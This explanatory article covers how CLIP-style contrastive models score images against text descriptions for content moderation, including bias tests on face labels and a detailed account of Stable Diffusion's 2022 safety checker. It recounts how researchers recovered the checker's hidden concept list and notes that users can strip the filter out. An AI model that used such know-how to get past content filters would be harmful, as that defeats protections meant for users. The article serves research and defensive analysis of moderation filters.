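# Defining prohibited content by text descriptions that contrastive models score

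## How a contrastive model scores content against a description

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images and videos a service will carry. Large services automate much of it, and an automated filter needs a definition of what to catch. One option is to write a short text, such as "nudity" or "graphic violence", and use a contrastive model to measure how well each image matches it. A contrastive model turns images and texts into vectors in one shared space. Training moves the vectors of matching images and texts closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart. The best-known contrastive model is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021.

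Developers soon began using contrastive models for moderation. Roboflow's *Zero-Shot Content Moderation with OpenAI's New CLIP Model* (2021) describes an online game in which players drew a given caption and CLIP scored the drawings. Some players submitted obscene drawings, so Roboflow, a computer vision company, had CLIP compare every drawing with the text "NSFW" ("not safe for work") and hid any that scored above a cutoff. It later added "racist symbols", "hate speech", "profanity" and "nudity" as well. Other players cheated by writing out the caption instead of drawing it, so Roboflow subtracted each drawing's similarity to "written letters" from its score. Each new rule required typing only a few words. Later cases include the safety checker of the image generator Stable Diffusion and Google's review of advertisements.

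### Three ways to specify prohibited content

Here, a description is a short text whose embedding stands for a category of content. An embedding is the vector that a model computes for an image or a text. The method is zero-shot, meaning that it needs no labelled examples of the task, and an operator can change the category by typing a different description. However, the operator does not define terms such as "nudity", so their meaning depends on the captions the model was trained on.

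A trained classifier learns what is prohibited from examples that people have labeled as allowed or prohibited. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that training usually takes thousands of examples and that the classifier is never given the policy itself, so it has to infer the rule from what the flagged items have in common. If the policy changes, somebody has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier. The classifier can be a very simple statistical model rather than a large network of its own. OpenAI's *CLIP* code page, for example, shows how to fit logistic regression to the image embeddings that CLIP already produces.

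The third way is a written policy that sets out rules, definitions and exceptions. Human moderators have long worked from such texts. A policy-reading model is a generative language or vision-language model that takes the policy and the content together and returns a verdict, so an edit to the policy takes effect the next time the model runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does this for text. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reading the policy afresh for every item takes time and computing power. Internally, it runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the content they flag to the policy-reading model.

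### From captions to a similarity score

CLIP has two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns text into a list of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained both on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The text in each pair was whatever people had put beside the picture, not a label written for a particular task.

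Training proceeds in batches. Take a batch of $N$ pairs. The encoders produce $N$ image vectors and $N$ text vectors, and the program scales each one to length 1. Call the results $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the images and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ for the texts. The program then computes the similarity of every image to every text, $N^2$ numbers in all, of which only $N$ belong to true pairs. The encoders' parameters shift so as to reduce this loss, as Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write it:

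$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model picks the right text for image $i$ out of all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability that it picks the right image for text $i$ out of all the images. The model also learns the scale $t$, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. Training assumes that every other text in the batch is irrelevant to the image, an assumption Zhai and colleagues call noisy and imperfect. If a batch contains two photographs of surgery, training pushes each away from the other's caption even when both captions fit both photographs.

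The dot product $x\cdot y$ is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

In practice, CLIP's similarity scores fall within a small part of that range. *CLIPScore* (2021), which proposed a measure of caption quality based on CLIP, reports no negative similarities in any of four collections of images and captions. A footnote in the paper puts typical values between roughly 0 and 0.4, so the measure multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to spread them out. Some researchers skip that step, so published scores for about the same quality of match can be around 0.75 or around 0.3. A threshold of 0.22 is near the middle of the range CLIP produces, though it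 looks lax on a scale that ends at 1.

The formula above also shows why no natural threshold exists. Adding the same constant to every similarity in the batch doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels in each fraction. CLIP's training rewards the model for ranking the right caption above the wrong ones, but it doesn't determine what a score of 0.24 means on its own.

### A description as a set of classifier weights

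A linear classifier multiplies each number in the image's vector $x$ by a weight, adds up the results and flags the image if the total exceeds a cutoff ($w\cdot x > \tau$). Normally the weights $w$ come from labelled examples. But the cosine similarity between an image and a description is also a sum of products, with the description's embedding in place of $w$. So when someone types "graphic violence", the text encoder returns the weights for a violence classifier without anyone having to label images for it.

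Radford and colleagues interpret zero-shot CLIP this way, and the construction is still standard. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) uses the text embeddings of class descriptions directly as its classifier's weights. A developer with some labelled examples can also adjust such an embedding to produce a learned prompt.

Across a broad set of image datasets, Radford and colleagues found that the zero-shot classifier, whose weights come from words alone, about matched a linear classifier fitted to four labelled examples per class on the same embeddings. Classifiers trained on the full data did 10 to 25 percent better on most of the datasets. The tasks were mostly ordinary recognition, such as telling pet breeds apart, where people rarely disagree about whether a label applies, so the results are at best a loose guide for a category like "hate speech".

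### Threshold and label set

Two rules can turn similarities into decisions. The first, which Roboflow used, looks at one description $d$ at a time and flags the image $x$ if

$$\cos(x,d) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. The second rule makes several descriptions $d_1,\dots,d_K$, the label set, compete for the image. It applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

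$$p_k=\frac{e^{s\cos(x,d_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s\cos(x,d_j)}}$$

The scale $s$ is 100 in OpenAI's released code. The filter flags the image if the largest share goes to a prohibited description.

The two rules can disagree about the same picture. In an invented example, a photograph of surgery has a similarity of 0.24 with "graphic violence", 0.27 with "a medical procedure" and 0.15 with "a landscape".

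| Rule | Calculation | Result for "graphic violence" |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.22 | 0.24 > 0.22 | Flagged |
| Softmax against "a medical procedure" | $1/(1+e^{3})$ | About 5%: not flagged |
| Softmax against "a landscape" | $1/(1+e^{-9})$ | Over 99.9%: flagged |

The photograph, the description and their similarity score of 0.24 are the same each time, so the verdict depends on the other descriptions the developer wrote. Anyone who sees "graphic violence: 99.9%" would think the image almost certainly shows graphic violence, but the figure only means that the image looks more like violence than like a landscape.

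The scale of 100 makes these percentages sensitive to small differences in cosine. Every 0.01 of difference multiplies the odds between two labels by about 2.7. In the demonstration on OpenAI's code page, CLIP sorts a small picture into one of 100 categories and gives "snake" 65% and "turtle" 12%, which means their cosines differ by less than 0.02.

A softmax also provides no way to reject every label. A single label gets 100% for any image, and the scores for several labels add up to 100% however badly they all fit. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) warns that any developer can define a class and the model will return some result. It also reports that CLIP's accuracy at naming celebrities in photographs fell from 59.2% with 100 possible names to 43.3% with 1,000.

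The correct verdict on the surgery photograph depends on the platform's policy and can't be determined from the scores. Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content*, the rules for Facebook on this subject, bans videos that show a person's exposed organs in a non-medical context. In a medical context, such videos stay up behind a warning screen, for adults only. Still images of exposed organs get the same restrictions in any context. So if the photograph shows the patient's organs, Facebook's rules would keep it up with a warning screen and an age limit. The description "graphic violence" doesn't distinguish videos from still images, or medical contexts from others, and doesn't mention warning screens or age limits.

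### Precision, recall and F1

Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and the usual way is to run the filter on content that people have already judged and count the mistakes. (A careful zero-shot filter therefore needs some labelled examples after all, if only for this step.) Precision is the share of flagged items that truly violate the rules. Recall is the share of violating items that the filter flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

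$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 images violate the rules and the filter flags 50 images, 15 of them correctly. Precision is 30%, recall is 75% and F1 is about 0.43. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and never reduces it, but it usually reduces precision. When violations are this rare, even a small rate of false alarms on the other 980 images can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

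F1 can make a bad filter look better than it is when violations are common. If half of the test items violate the rules, a filter that flags everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a test of whether policy-reading models follow the policy they are given. The test has 2,000 items but only 265 images, because each image appears under several policies, and nearly all of the images are allowed under one policy and blocked under another. On the first half of the test, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 of 65.9 out of 100. Its accuracy was 50.0%, no better than chance, and it got 2.0 on a separate score for changing the verdict when the policy changes.

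Stronger models did better but still scored well below human reviewers. Averaged over both halves, Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview reached an F1 of 70.6 and the researchers' purpose-built model reached 76.9, compared with 90.1 for human reviewers. A filter built on a fixed description would necessarily fail this kind of test because it gives an image the same score under every policy. The verdict can change only if somebody rewrites the description or moves the threshold.

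### The wording and length of a description

Changing the words of a description changes its vector, and so changes the classifier. Captions on the web are seldom a single word, and a bare label like "crane" could mean a bird or a machine. Radford and colleagues therefore put each label into a prompt template, "A photo of a {label}." This template alone raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of object. Averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5 points. For narrower tasks they added context, such as "a type of pet". These phrases change the scores even though a human reader would understand the category the same way, so a filter's definition of "graphic violence" includes the template around it.

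A whole content policy is too long for CLIP's text encoder. The 2021 paper gives the maximum length as 76 tokens (words and pieces of words), and the code that OpenAI released uses 77. That is three or four sentences, according to Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*. Meta's section on violent and graphic content runs to roughly a thousand words. The image captions in *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (2023) average 1,111 words, or 1,279 CLIP tokens, and at that rate Meta's section is about fifteen times the limit. It is also only one section of the company's rules. In *Written for Lawyers or Users?*, Nahrgang, Weidmann and colleagues (2025) compared the community guidelines of 89 social media platforms and found that the largest platforms tend to have the longest and most complex guidelines, and that guidelines seem to grow with new regulation.

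The usable length is shorter still. *Long-CLIP* (2024) fed CLIP increasingly long captions and checked how often it found the right match. Accuracy rose only slowly after 20 tokens, so the paper estimates that CLIP's effective limit is at most 20 tokens. Lavoie and colleagues put copies of the empty sentence "This is a photo." in front of informative captions. The text still fitted within the input limit, but the model matched it to images less well because the useful words came later. An exception at the end of a three-sentence description is therefore likely to affect the score less than it would at the start.

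SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), a newer model from Google DeepMind, keeps the two encoders but trains them with a different loss, which Zhai and colleagues first proposed. This loss treats each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question, and the model's estimate that the pair matches is $1/(1+e^{-(t\,x\cdot y+b)})$, with both $t$ and $b$ learned. The constant no longer cancels, so training gives each individual score a fixed meaning, although the score estimates whether a caption belongs to an image, not whether the image breaks the rules. SigLIP 2 also learned to write captions and fill in hidden parts of images, and its training data covers 109 languages, with 90% of the pairs from English web pages. At the same model size and image resolution, it gets 78.2% on ImageNet without labelled examples, compared with 68.3% for CLIP.

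SigLIP 2's text limit is 64 tokens, a little below CLIP's. In the padding test by Lavoie and colleagues, SigLIP 2 and its predecessor lost far more accuracy than CLIP, even with only one or two empty sentences added.

The short limit is specific to this family of encoders. *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) describes a recent move towards embedding models built from large generative vision-language models. One of these, which Alibaba's Tongyi Lab presents in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), accepts up to 32,000 tokens, many times the length of Meta's section. The model still has to compress the text into a single vector to compare it with the image, and a clause such as "unless in a medical context" may be lost.

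## OpenAI's 2021 tests of harmful labels on photographs of faces

In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI tested how CLIP labels people when some of the available labels are insults. They used 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a set of face photographs balanced by race, gender and age. CLIP had to match each portrait to one of 21 labels. Fourteen were demographic, one for men and one for women in each of FairFace's seven race categories. Three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). FairFace crops its pictures to the face, so they could show no evidence of a crime, and any match to a crime or non-human label was an error.

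CLIP assigned a non-human label to 4.9% of the portraits. The rate was about 14% for faces that FairFace labels Black and under 8% for every other group. CLIP assigned crime-related labels to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women.

| FairFace group | Crime-related labels | Non-human labels |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
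| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The two columns rank the groups differently. Black faces had by far the highest rate of non-human labels but the fourth-highest rate of crime-related labels. The two rates add up to between 30% and 32% for Indian, Black and White faces. A single "harmful label" rate would therefore make these three groups look alike, although nearly half of the errors on Black faces classed a person as an animal.

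The surprisingly high crime figure for White faces may be due to their weak harmless label. In a separate test of race classification on FairFace, CLIP correctly classified 58.3% of White faces and 91.3% of all others. People who caption a photograph of a White person probably seldom mention race, so "white man" would be a poor match and "criminal" could easily score higher. Captions linking White people to crime are a less likely cause, at least if CLIP's unpublished training data resembles LAION-400M, a public collection of web images. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found that White people appeared alongside crime words in that collection 22% less often than expected.

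### Adding the label "child"

The errors also varied with age. About a third of the children under 10 received a crime-related or non-human label, compared with 10% to 19% of people in each age group from 20 up. The researchers then added the label "child" and ran the classification again.

| Age | Harmful labels, original set | Harmful labels with "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
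| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The harmful labels and their similarity to each portrait were the same in both runs. Only the competition had changed. Under the softmax rule, the ratio between the shares of any two labels $a$ and $b$ depends on those two labels alone:

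$$\frac{p_a}{p_b}=e^{s(\cos(x,d_a)-\cos(x,d_b))}$$

Adding a label reduces the shares of all the others by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. In an invented example that ignores the remaining labels, a toddler's portrait has a similarity of 0.22 with "animal" and 0.21 with the highest-scoring label for men and women. With the scale at 100, "animal" ranks first with 73%. If "child" is then added with a similarity of 0.25, it gets 94% and "animal" drops below 5%, though "animal" still has 2.7 times the share of the adult label.

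Adding a harmless label can therefore only move images out of the harmful categories, never into them, and the rate did fall in all nine age groups. The size of the fall depends on how many portraits the new label fits best. "Child" removed most of the errors on children under 10 and half of those on people aged 10 to 19, but barely changed the rate for adults. Adults already had a label that described them correctly, and a harmful label still scored higher for about one in six of them, so the lack of a "child" label can't fully explain the errors.

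### Members of Congress

A second experiment used official photographs of members of the US Congress. This time the researchers kept every label whose softmax probability exceeded a threshold, first 4% and then 0.5%. The labels still competed with each other, which does not happen in a filter that compares a single cosine similarity with a cutoff.

When the labels were 300 occupations and the threshold was 4%, the top labels for both sexes included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At a threshold of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

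A second label set combined all the labels that image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same photographs. CLIP attached words about hair and appearance, such as "blonde", more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. The only occupations it attached more often to women were "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge". When the researchers lowered the threshold from 4% to 0.5%, the labels that distinguished men changed to words such as "suit" and "tie". This may be partly because "executive" and "military person", which had not appeared for women at 4%, now appeared for both sexes.

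Lowering the threshold from 4% to 0.5% means accepting labels whose cosine is only about 0.02 lower, if the scale is 100. At most 25 labels can reach 4% for one photograph, while as many as 200 can reach 0.5%. With 300 labels, an even split would give each one 0.33%, so a label at 0.5% has only 1.5 times an equal share. A moderation team that lowers such a threshold to catch more violations will also accept many labels that match the image only weakly.

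### Label sets with no harmless answer

CLIP can't reject every label, so it may assign a harmful one to a person's photograph if the developer forgot to include a harmless label that fits. The same can happen with ordinary content rules. If a filter's only labels are "a stabbing" and "a street scene", it has to put a photograph of a cook holding a knife under one of them.

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) repeated the OpenAI experiment with "human being" as the only harmless label. They used 597 studio portraits of people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts, and tested OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP. One large model, trained on 2 billion image-text pairs, labelled 77% of the Black men and 61% of the White men "criminal". A model of the same design trained on 400 million pairs gave that label to 12% of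 the Black men and 8% of the White men.

Most of the apparent effect of the larger dataset was a shift from one accusatory label to another. For Black men, the "suspicious person" rate fell by about 65 percentage points, while the "human being" rate rose by about one. In a smaller model, the larger dataset reduced the "criminal" rate for Black men from 99% to 80%. The researchers warn that changing the labels, or even replacing "human being" with a synonym, could reverse such results.

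Adding "none of these" as a label wouldn't let CLIP decline to choose, because the text encoder would turn the phrase into one more vector to match. A model needs a separate way to refuse. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) built one for SteerViT, a different kind of image model that highlights whatever part of a picture a text names. SteerViT applies a softmax over regions of the image, so it always highlights something, even when the text is "the criminal" and the picture only shows people at work. The researchers measured how well its output separated requests it should answer, such as "the police officer", from those it should refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original model scored 0.52, and a version with an additional output trained to mean "no answer" scored 0.997. But the new version refused 99.8% of the sensitive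 words it had seen in training and only 62% of those it had not, so the developer still has to anticipate many of the words it should refuse.

### Repeating the test on later models

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested the 21 labels on 10,954 FairFace portraits with two CLIP models and four OpenCLIP models. The larger CLIP model gave crime-related labels to 13% of the portraits, about the same share as in 2021. The smaller one did so for 8%, and the OpenCLIP models for 3% to 6%. Non-human labels had become very rare, with every model giving them to 0% or 1% of the portraits.

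The drop in non-human labels is hard to interpret, because the larger CLIP model has the same design as the one that OpenAI tested in 2021. The wording may have contributed, since the 2025 test put every label into the phrase "a photo of a", and the researchers caution that other templates might change the scores. They tried three templates on another set of photographs and considered the results stable, because their bias measure changed by at most 0.02 in cosine similarity. But when cosine similarities are multiplied by 100, a difference of 0.02 changes the odds between two labels by a factor of about seven.

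The OpenCLIP results also show how much the label set matters. A large model trained on 2 billion pairs gave crime-related labels to 3% of these faces when 14 demographic labels were available. When the only alternative was "human being", a model of the same design and training size had labeled most of the Black, Latino and White men in the studio portraits as criminals. The two tests used different photographs, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

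Fewer errors did not mean more equal ones. The OpenCLIP model with the 3% rate gave crime-related labels to one sex roughly 3.7 times as often as to the other, compared with about 1.2 times for the larger CLIP model. (Such ratios get large easily when the rates are this low.)

One attempted remedy, removing the directions that represent race and gender from the text embeddings, made the errors more frequent. In the smaller CLIP model it nearly eliminated the gap between men and women, but the share of portraits with a crime-related label rose from 8% to 28%. In the larger model the share rose from 13% to 30%. A likely reason is that the method also alters harmless labels such as "a photo of a black woman", whose match with the portrait depends on the information removed. These labels are then less likely to outscore the crime-related ones.

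Al Sahili and colleagues also gave the models 12 descriptions of character, six favourable ("a sincere person") and six unfavourable ("a threatening person"), with no neutral option. The smaller CLIP model chose an unfavourable description for 62% of the portraits. An OpenCLIP model of the same size, trained on 400 million pairs, did so for 16%. Nobody can check these choices against a right answer, because a cropped portrait doesn't show whether a person is sincere.

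### Filters with a single description

These error rates do not apply to a threshold filter, which has no competing labels. If the toddler's similarity of 0.22 with "animal" is above the threshold, the filter flags the portrait, and adding a "child" label would not change that. The ranking of the groups could also change. If White faces received so many crime labels because their similarity with "white man" was low, they would not have that disadvantage in a threshold filter. The filter would still flag a group more often if that group's faces were closer to "criminal" in the vector space.

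To predict how such a filter treats different groups, one has to compare the similarities themselves. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, did this for 131 CLIP models. For each word or image $w$ that represents a group, they took its average cosine with pleasant words or images and subtracted its average cosine with unpleasant ones. Call the result $s(w)$. The bias between groups $X$ and $Y$ is then

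$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{standard deviation}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

They ran 26 such tests on every model, with pairs such as European American and African American, young and old, and flowers and insects. In 70% of the 3,406 results, $d$ was at least 0.2 in the expected direction, for example with European Americans closer to the pleasant items. That share includes tests that weren't about people, such as the one on flowers and insects, so it isn't the rate for groups of people. Pleasantness is also only a stand-in for descriptions such as "criminal" or "graphic violence".

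The training dataset predicted the bias better than anything else about the model, while the architecture made little difference. Models trained on datasets filtered to improve benchmark scores tended to be more biased. A developer who picks a CLIP model for its ImageNet accuracy may therefore end up with a more biased one.

A developer can't rely on a published bias ranking either. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) compared 29 CLIP models on photographs of people, first on the whole collection and then on groups of similar images. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. Low bias on face portraits is weak evidence of low bias on the images a particular platform receives, so its operator would have to measure false alarms on those images for each demographic group.

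## Stable Diffusion's safety checker of 2022

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could download and run on their own computers. Its safety checker replaces a generated image with a black one if CLIP places the image too close to any of 17 stored vectors. Each vector has its own threshold, and the checker does not score the image against harmless labels, so it follows the same basic rule as Roboflow's filter for drawings. The developers published the code and the vectors but not the words the vectors encode. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, recovered the words within about two months.

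Stability AI announced a controlled release of Stable Diffusion for researchers 12 days before the public release, and that version had no filter at first. The developers added the safety checker three days before the model went public.

### The two-stage rule

The checker runs after the generator has finished an image and before the user sees it. It checks only the image, not the prompt. A large version of CLIP turns the image into a vector of 768 numbers, and the checker computes the cosine similarity between this vector and each of 20 stored vectors. Seventeen of these represent prohibited concepts. The other three represent "special care concepts", which can't block an image by themselves. If the image matches one of these three, the checker lowers the blocking thresholds for all 17 prohibited concepts by 0.01.

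The code is in Hugging Face's *safety checker* (2023). Hugging Face is a company that hosts open models and maintains Diffusers, a widely used software library for image generators. Leaving out some rounding, the procedure is:

```
x = CLIP embedding of the generated image
adjustment = 0

for each of the 3 special care concepts c:
    if cos(x, c) - threshold(c) + adjustment > 0:
        adjustment = 0.01

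for each of the 17 prohibited concepts c:
    if cos(x, c) - threshold(c) + adjustment > 0:
        flag the image

if the image is flagged:
    show a black image instead
```

(The pseudocode that Rando and colleagues printed has the two values of the adjustment the wrong way round.)

Suppose the generator makes two beach scenes, one with adults in swimsuits and one with a family and a toddler. The similarities below are invented, but the thresholds are real. Assume both images stay under the thresholds of all the other concepts.

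| | Adults on a beach | Family with a toddler |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity with "young child" (threshold 0.22) | 0.150 | 0.230 |
| Adjustment | 0 | 0.01 |
| Similarity with "nude" (threshold 0.19) | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| Similarity − threshold + adjustment | −0.007 | 0.003 |
| Result | Shown | Blocked |

The two pictures are equally harmless and equally similar to "nude", but the checker blocks the one with the toddler. This is defensible, since letting through a sexual image of a child is much worse than blocking a holiday scene. An adjustment of 0.01 is large here because all 17 thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22.

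According to a comment in the code, developers can raise the starting value of the adjustment to make the filter stricter, but doing so exposes a bug. When an image matches a special care concept, the code sets the adjustment to 0.01 instead of adding 0.01 to it. With a starting value of 0.03, the filter therefore becomes more lenient for images that resemble children, although the second stage is meant to make it stricter. The same file has another version of the function, for a different model format, which does not apply the starting value to the 17 thresholds. Neither problem arises with the default starting value of zero.

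People set the thresholds by judgement. *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert's contribution to Stable Diffusion's model card, describes a "hand-engineered weight" for each concept. Boykis (2022), who had worked on content moderation, writes in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* that she was struck that such an advanced image generator still relied on cutoffs and a short list set by hand.

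### What the 17 descriptions cover

A text encoder always turns the same phrase into the same vector, so anyone with the encoder can test a guess. Rando and colleagues ran the 10,000 most common English words through CLIP, along with lists of obscene words, body parts and popular Reddit forums, and looked for vectors identical to the stored ones. They recovered 15 of the 17 prohibited concepts and two of the three special care concepts exactly, and found close matches for the rest. They later learned that LAION, the organisation behind the model's training images, had a plain list of the concepts online, with no links to it. The list confirmed their results and supplied the missing phrases.

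All 17 concepts are about nudity or sex. They include "nude", "sexual", "porn" and "explicit content", and one refers to child nudity. The three special care concepts are "young child", "young girl" and "little girl", so an image of a boy can trigger the stricter thresholds only if it is similar enough to "young child" or one of the two phrases about girls. LAION's list has five special care concepts, and Rando and colleagues could not find out why Stable Diffusion uses only three of them.

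The exact matches also show that the developers embedded bare words and short phrases, without a template such as "A photo of a {label}", which had made CLIP more accurate at recognising ordinary objects.

Nothing on the list concerns violence or gore. When the generator produces a picture of a bloody wound, the checker compares it with 17 words and phrases about sex and nudity, gets low scores and shows the picture. Every step works as designed. Lowering the thresholds would be a poor remedy, because a picture's similarity to "nude" doesn't measure how violent it is, and the checker would start blocking many harmless pictures of people. The special care concepts don't help with violent images of children either, because they only lower the thresholds for sexual content.

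CLIP's text encoder accepts "graphic violence" as readily as "nude", so a first attempt at covering gore would have taken one more description and one more threshold. A trained classifier also fails to cover violence if its training examples include no violent images, and fixing it takes more work. Even the easier fix, however, requires someone to know that it is needed.

The omission is odd because Stable Diffusion's model card, which Boykis quotes, lists "egregious violence and gore" among the model's misuses, along with demeaning portrayals of people and cultures, disinformation, impersonation without consent, sexual content shown to people who haven't agreed to see it, and copyright violations. The checker addresses only sexual content. A longer list of descriptions could have covered gore and perhaps some demeaning portrayals, but not impersonation or copyright, because a picture doesn't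 show whether its subject consented or whether the user has a licence.

Coverage was incomplete even for the concepts on the list, as Rando and colleagues found that some sexual images also got through.

### Harmless images that the checker blocked

Rando and colleagues generated 15 images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. None was explicit, but the checker blocked eight. When they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 15 images, the true rate for Trump could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. The researchers did not try to measure how often this happens with other people.

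The blocked images all exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some were also close to "uncensored" and "18+". These words are warnings that people attach to posts for many reasons besides nudity, not descriptions of anything visible. The images may have matched them because the captions CLIP learned from often put such words next to pictures of Trump, for example on political commentary labeled "uncensored". OpenAI never published the training data, so outsiders can't check this.

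The lack of competing labels probably contributed, because "a man in a swimming pool" would surely fit these images better than "nsfw" does.

Having 17 separate tests also adds to the false alarms, because one match is enough to block an image. If each concept wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless images and no two concepts flagged the same one, the checker would block 8.5% of harmless images. The real total would be lower, since many of the concepts are near-synonyms and tend to flag the same images.

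Boykis got a black image when she asked for a picture with dolphins. Rando and colleagues describe abstract images that matched both "nude" and a special care concept. In each case the user saw only a warning about "potential NSFW content" and advice to try another prompt or random seed. The code calculates which concepts an image matched and by how much, but it returns only a yes or no, so Boykis couldn't tell which concept her image had matched.

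A black image also doesn't show whether the error came from the checker or the image generator. RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily*, a conference magazine, mentions that the prompt "Asian woman" could unexpectedly result in a blocked image. That may have been a false alarm, but Stable Diffusion was trained on unfiltered web images and sometimes produced nudity that nobody had requested. If that happened here, the checker was right to block the image and the error was the generator's.

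These cases are not enough to calculate an error rate, which requires a labelled collection of images such as the later benchmark UnsafeBench. Before that benchmark, *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) had already used other classifiers to count inappropriate images automatically, citing the checker's "high false positive rate".

### The dispute over the hidden list

The developers told Rando and colleagues that they withheld the words to minimise users' exposure to explicit content. Their other reason, given in natolambert's model card text, was that hiding the concepts makes the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

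The second reason is weak. The checker runs on the user's own computer, so every user has the vectors, and CLIP's text encoder is public. Embedding a phrase therefore hides it only from people who can't guess it, and the vocabulary of a nudity filter is easy to guess. Testing the whole word list took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone can rent cheaply. People who want prohibited images don't need the list anyway, because they can remove the checker from their copy of the software.

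The list might be easier to keep secret on a hosted service, where the vectors never leave the company's servers, but Rando and colleagues object to secrecy there too. They criticise OpenAI for describing the filter of its image generator DALL·E only in general terms, and warn that a hidden list could be used for censorship. A stored vector for the name of a politician or a protest movement would look like any other row of numbers.

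Their main complaint is that, without documentation, developers who built products on Stable Diffusion could not assess what the filter missed or add stronger filters of their own. The lack of documentation could also easily mislead people. One commenter under natolambert's text asked for "at least broad hints" about what the checker detects besides nudity, assuming that it detected something else. An app for teenagers built on the same assumption would have had no protection against gore.

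Rando and colleagues accept that sparing users explicit terms is a valid aim, but think the drawbacks outweigh it. The two positions were easier to reconcile than this suggests. One sentence explaining that the checker covers nudity and sexual content but not violence would have given developers most of the information they needed, without explicit terms. The full list could have gone in a separate file behind a warning.

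Hugging Face's *Diffusers' Ethical Guidelines* commit the project to transparency and to explaining its choices to users. Yet most fields in the *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* from CompVis, the research group that shared the checker, contain only the words "More information needed".

After the list became public, some people tried to change the filter. In a forum thread titled *Custom Safety checker class*, a developer pasted in the 17 concepts and asked for help with a version that would accept different ones. A filter made of descriptions is supposed to allow such changes, but developers who had only the vectors could not make them without replacing vectors whose meaning they didn't know.

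### What the Diffusers library and later generators use

Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* from 2025 still lists the 2022 checker as a component of the original Stable Diffusion pipeline, which requires it by default. Researchers also use its method as a baseline, as in Poppi's *Hyperbolic Safety Aware Vision Language* (2025). An unofficial version online in 2026, littletry's *nsfw-filter-custom*, lets users loosen the ordinary thresholds but not the detection of special care concepts. Changing the thresholds doesn't add concepts, so this version has the same gap for violence as the original.

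Newer models mostly run without the safety checker. According to a reply in the forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker*, the Diffusers pipeline for SDXL, a later and larger Stable Diffusion model, doesn't include the checker, and users who want it have to add it themselves. The pipelines in Hugging Face's *Flux2*, which run Black Forest Labs' recent FLUX.2 models, have no safety checker component either.

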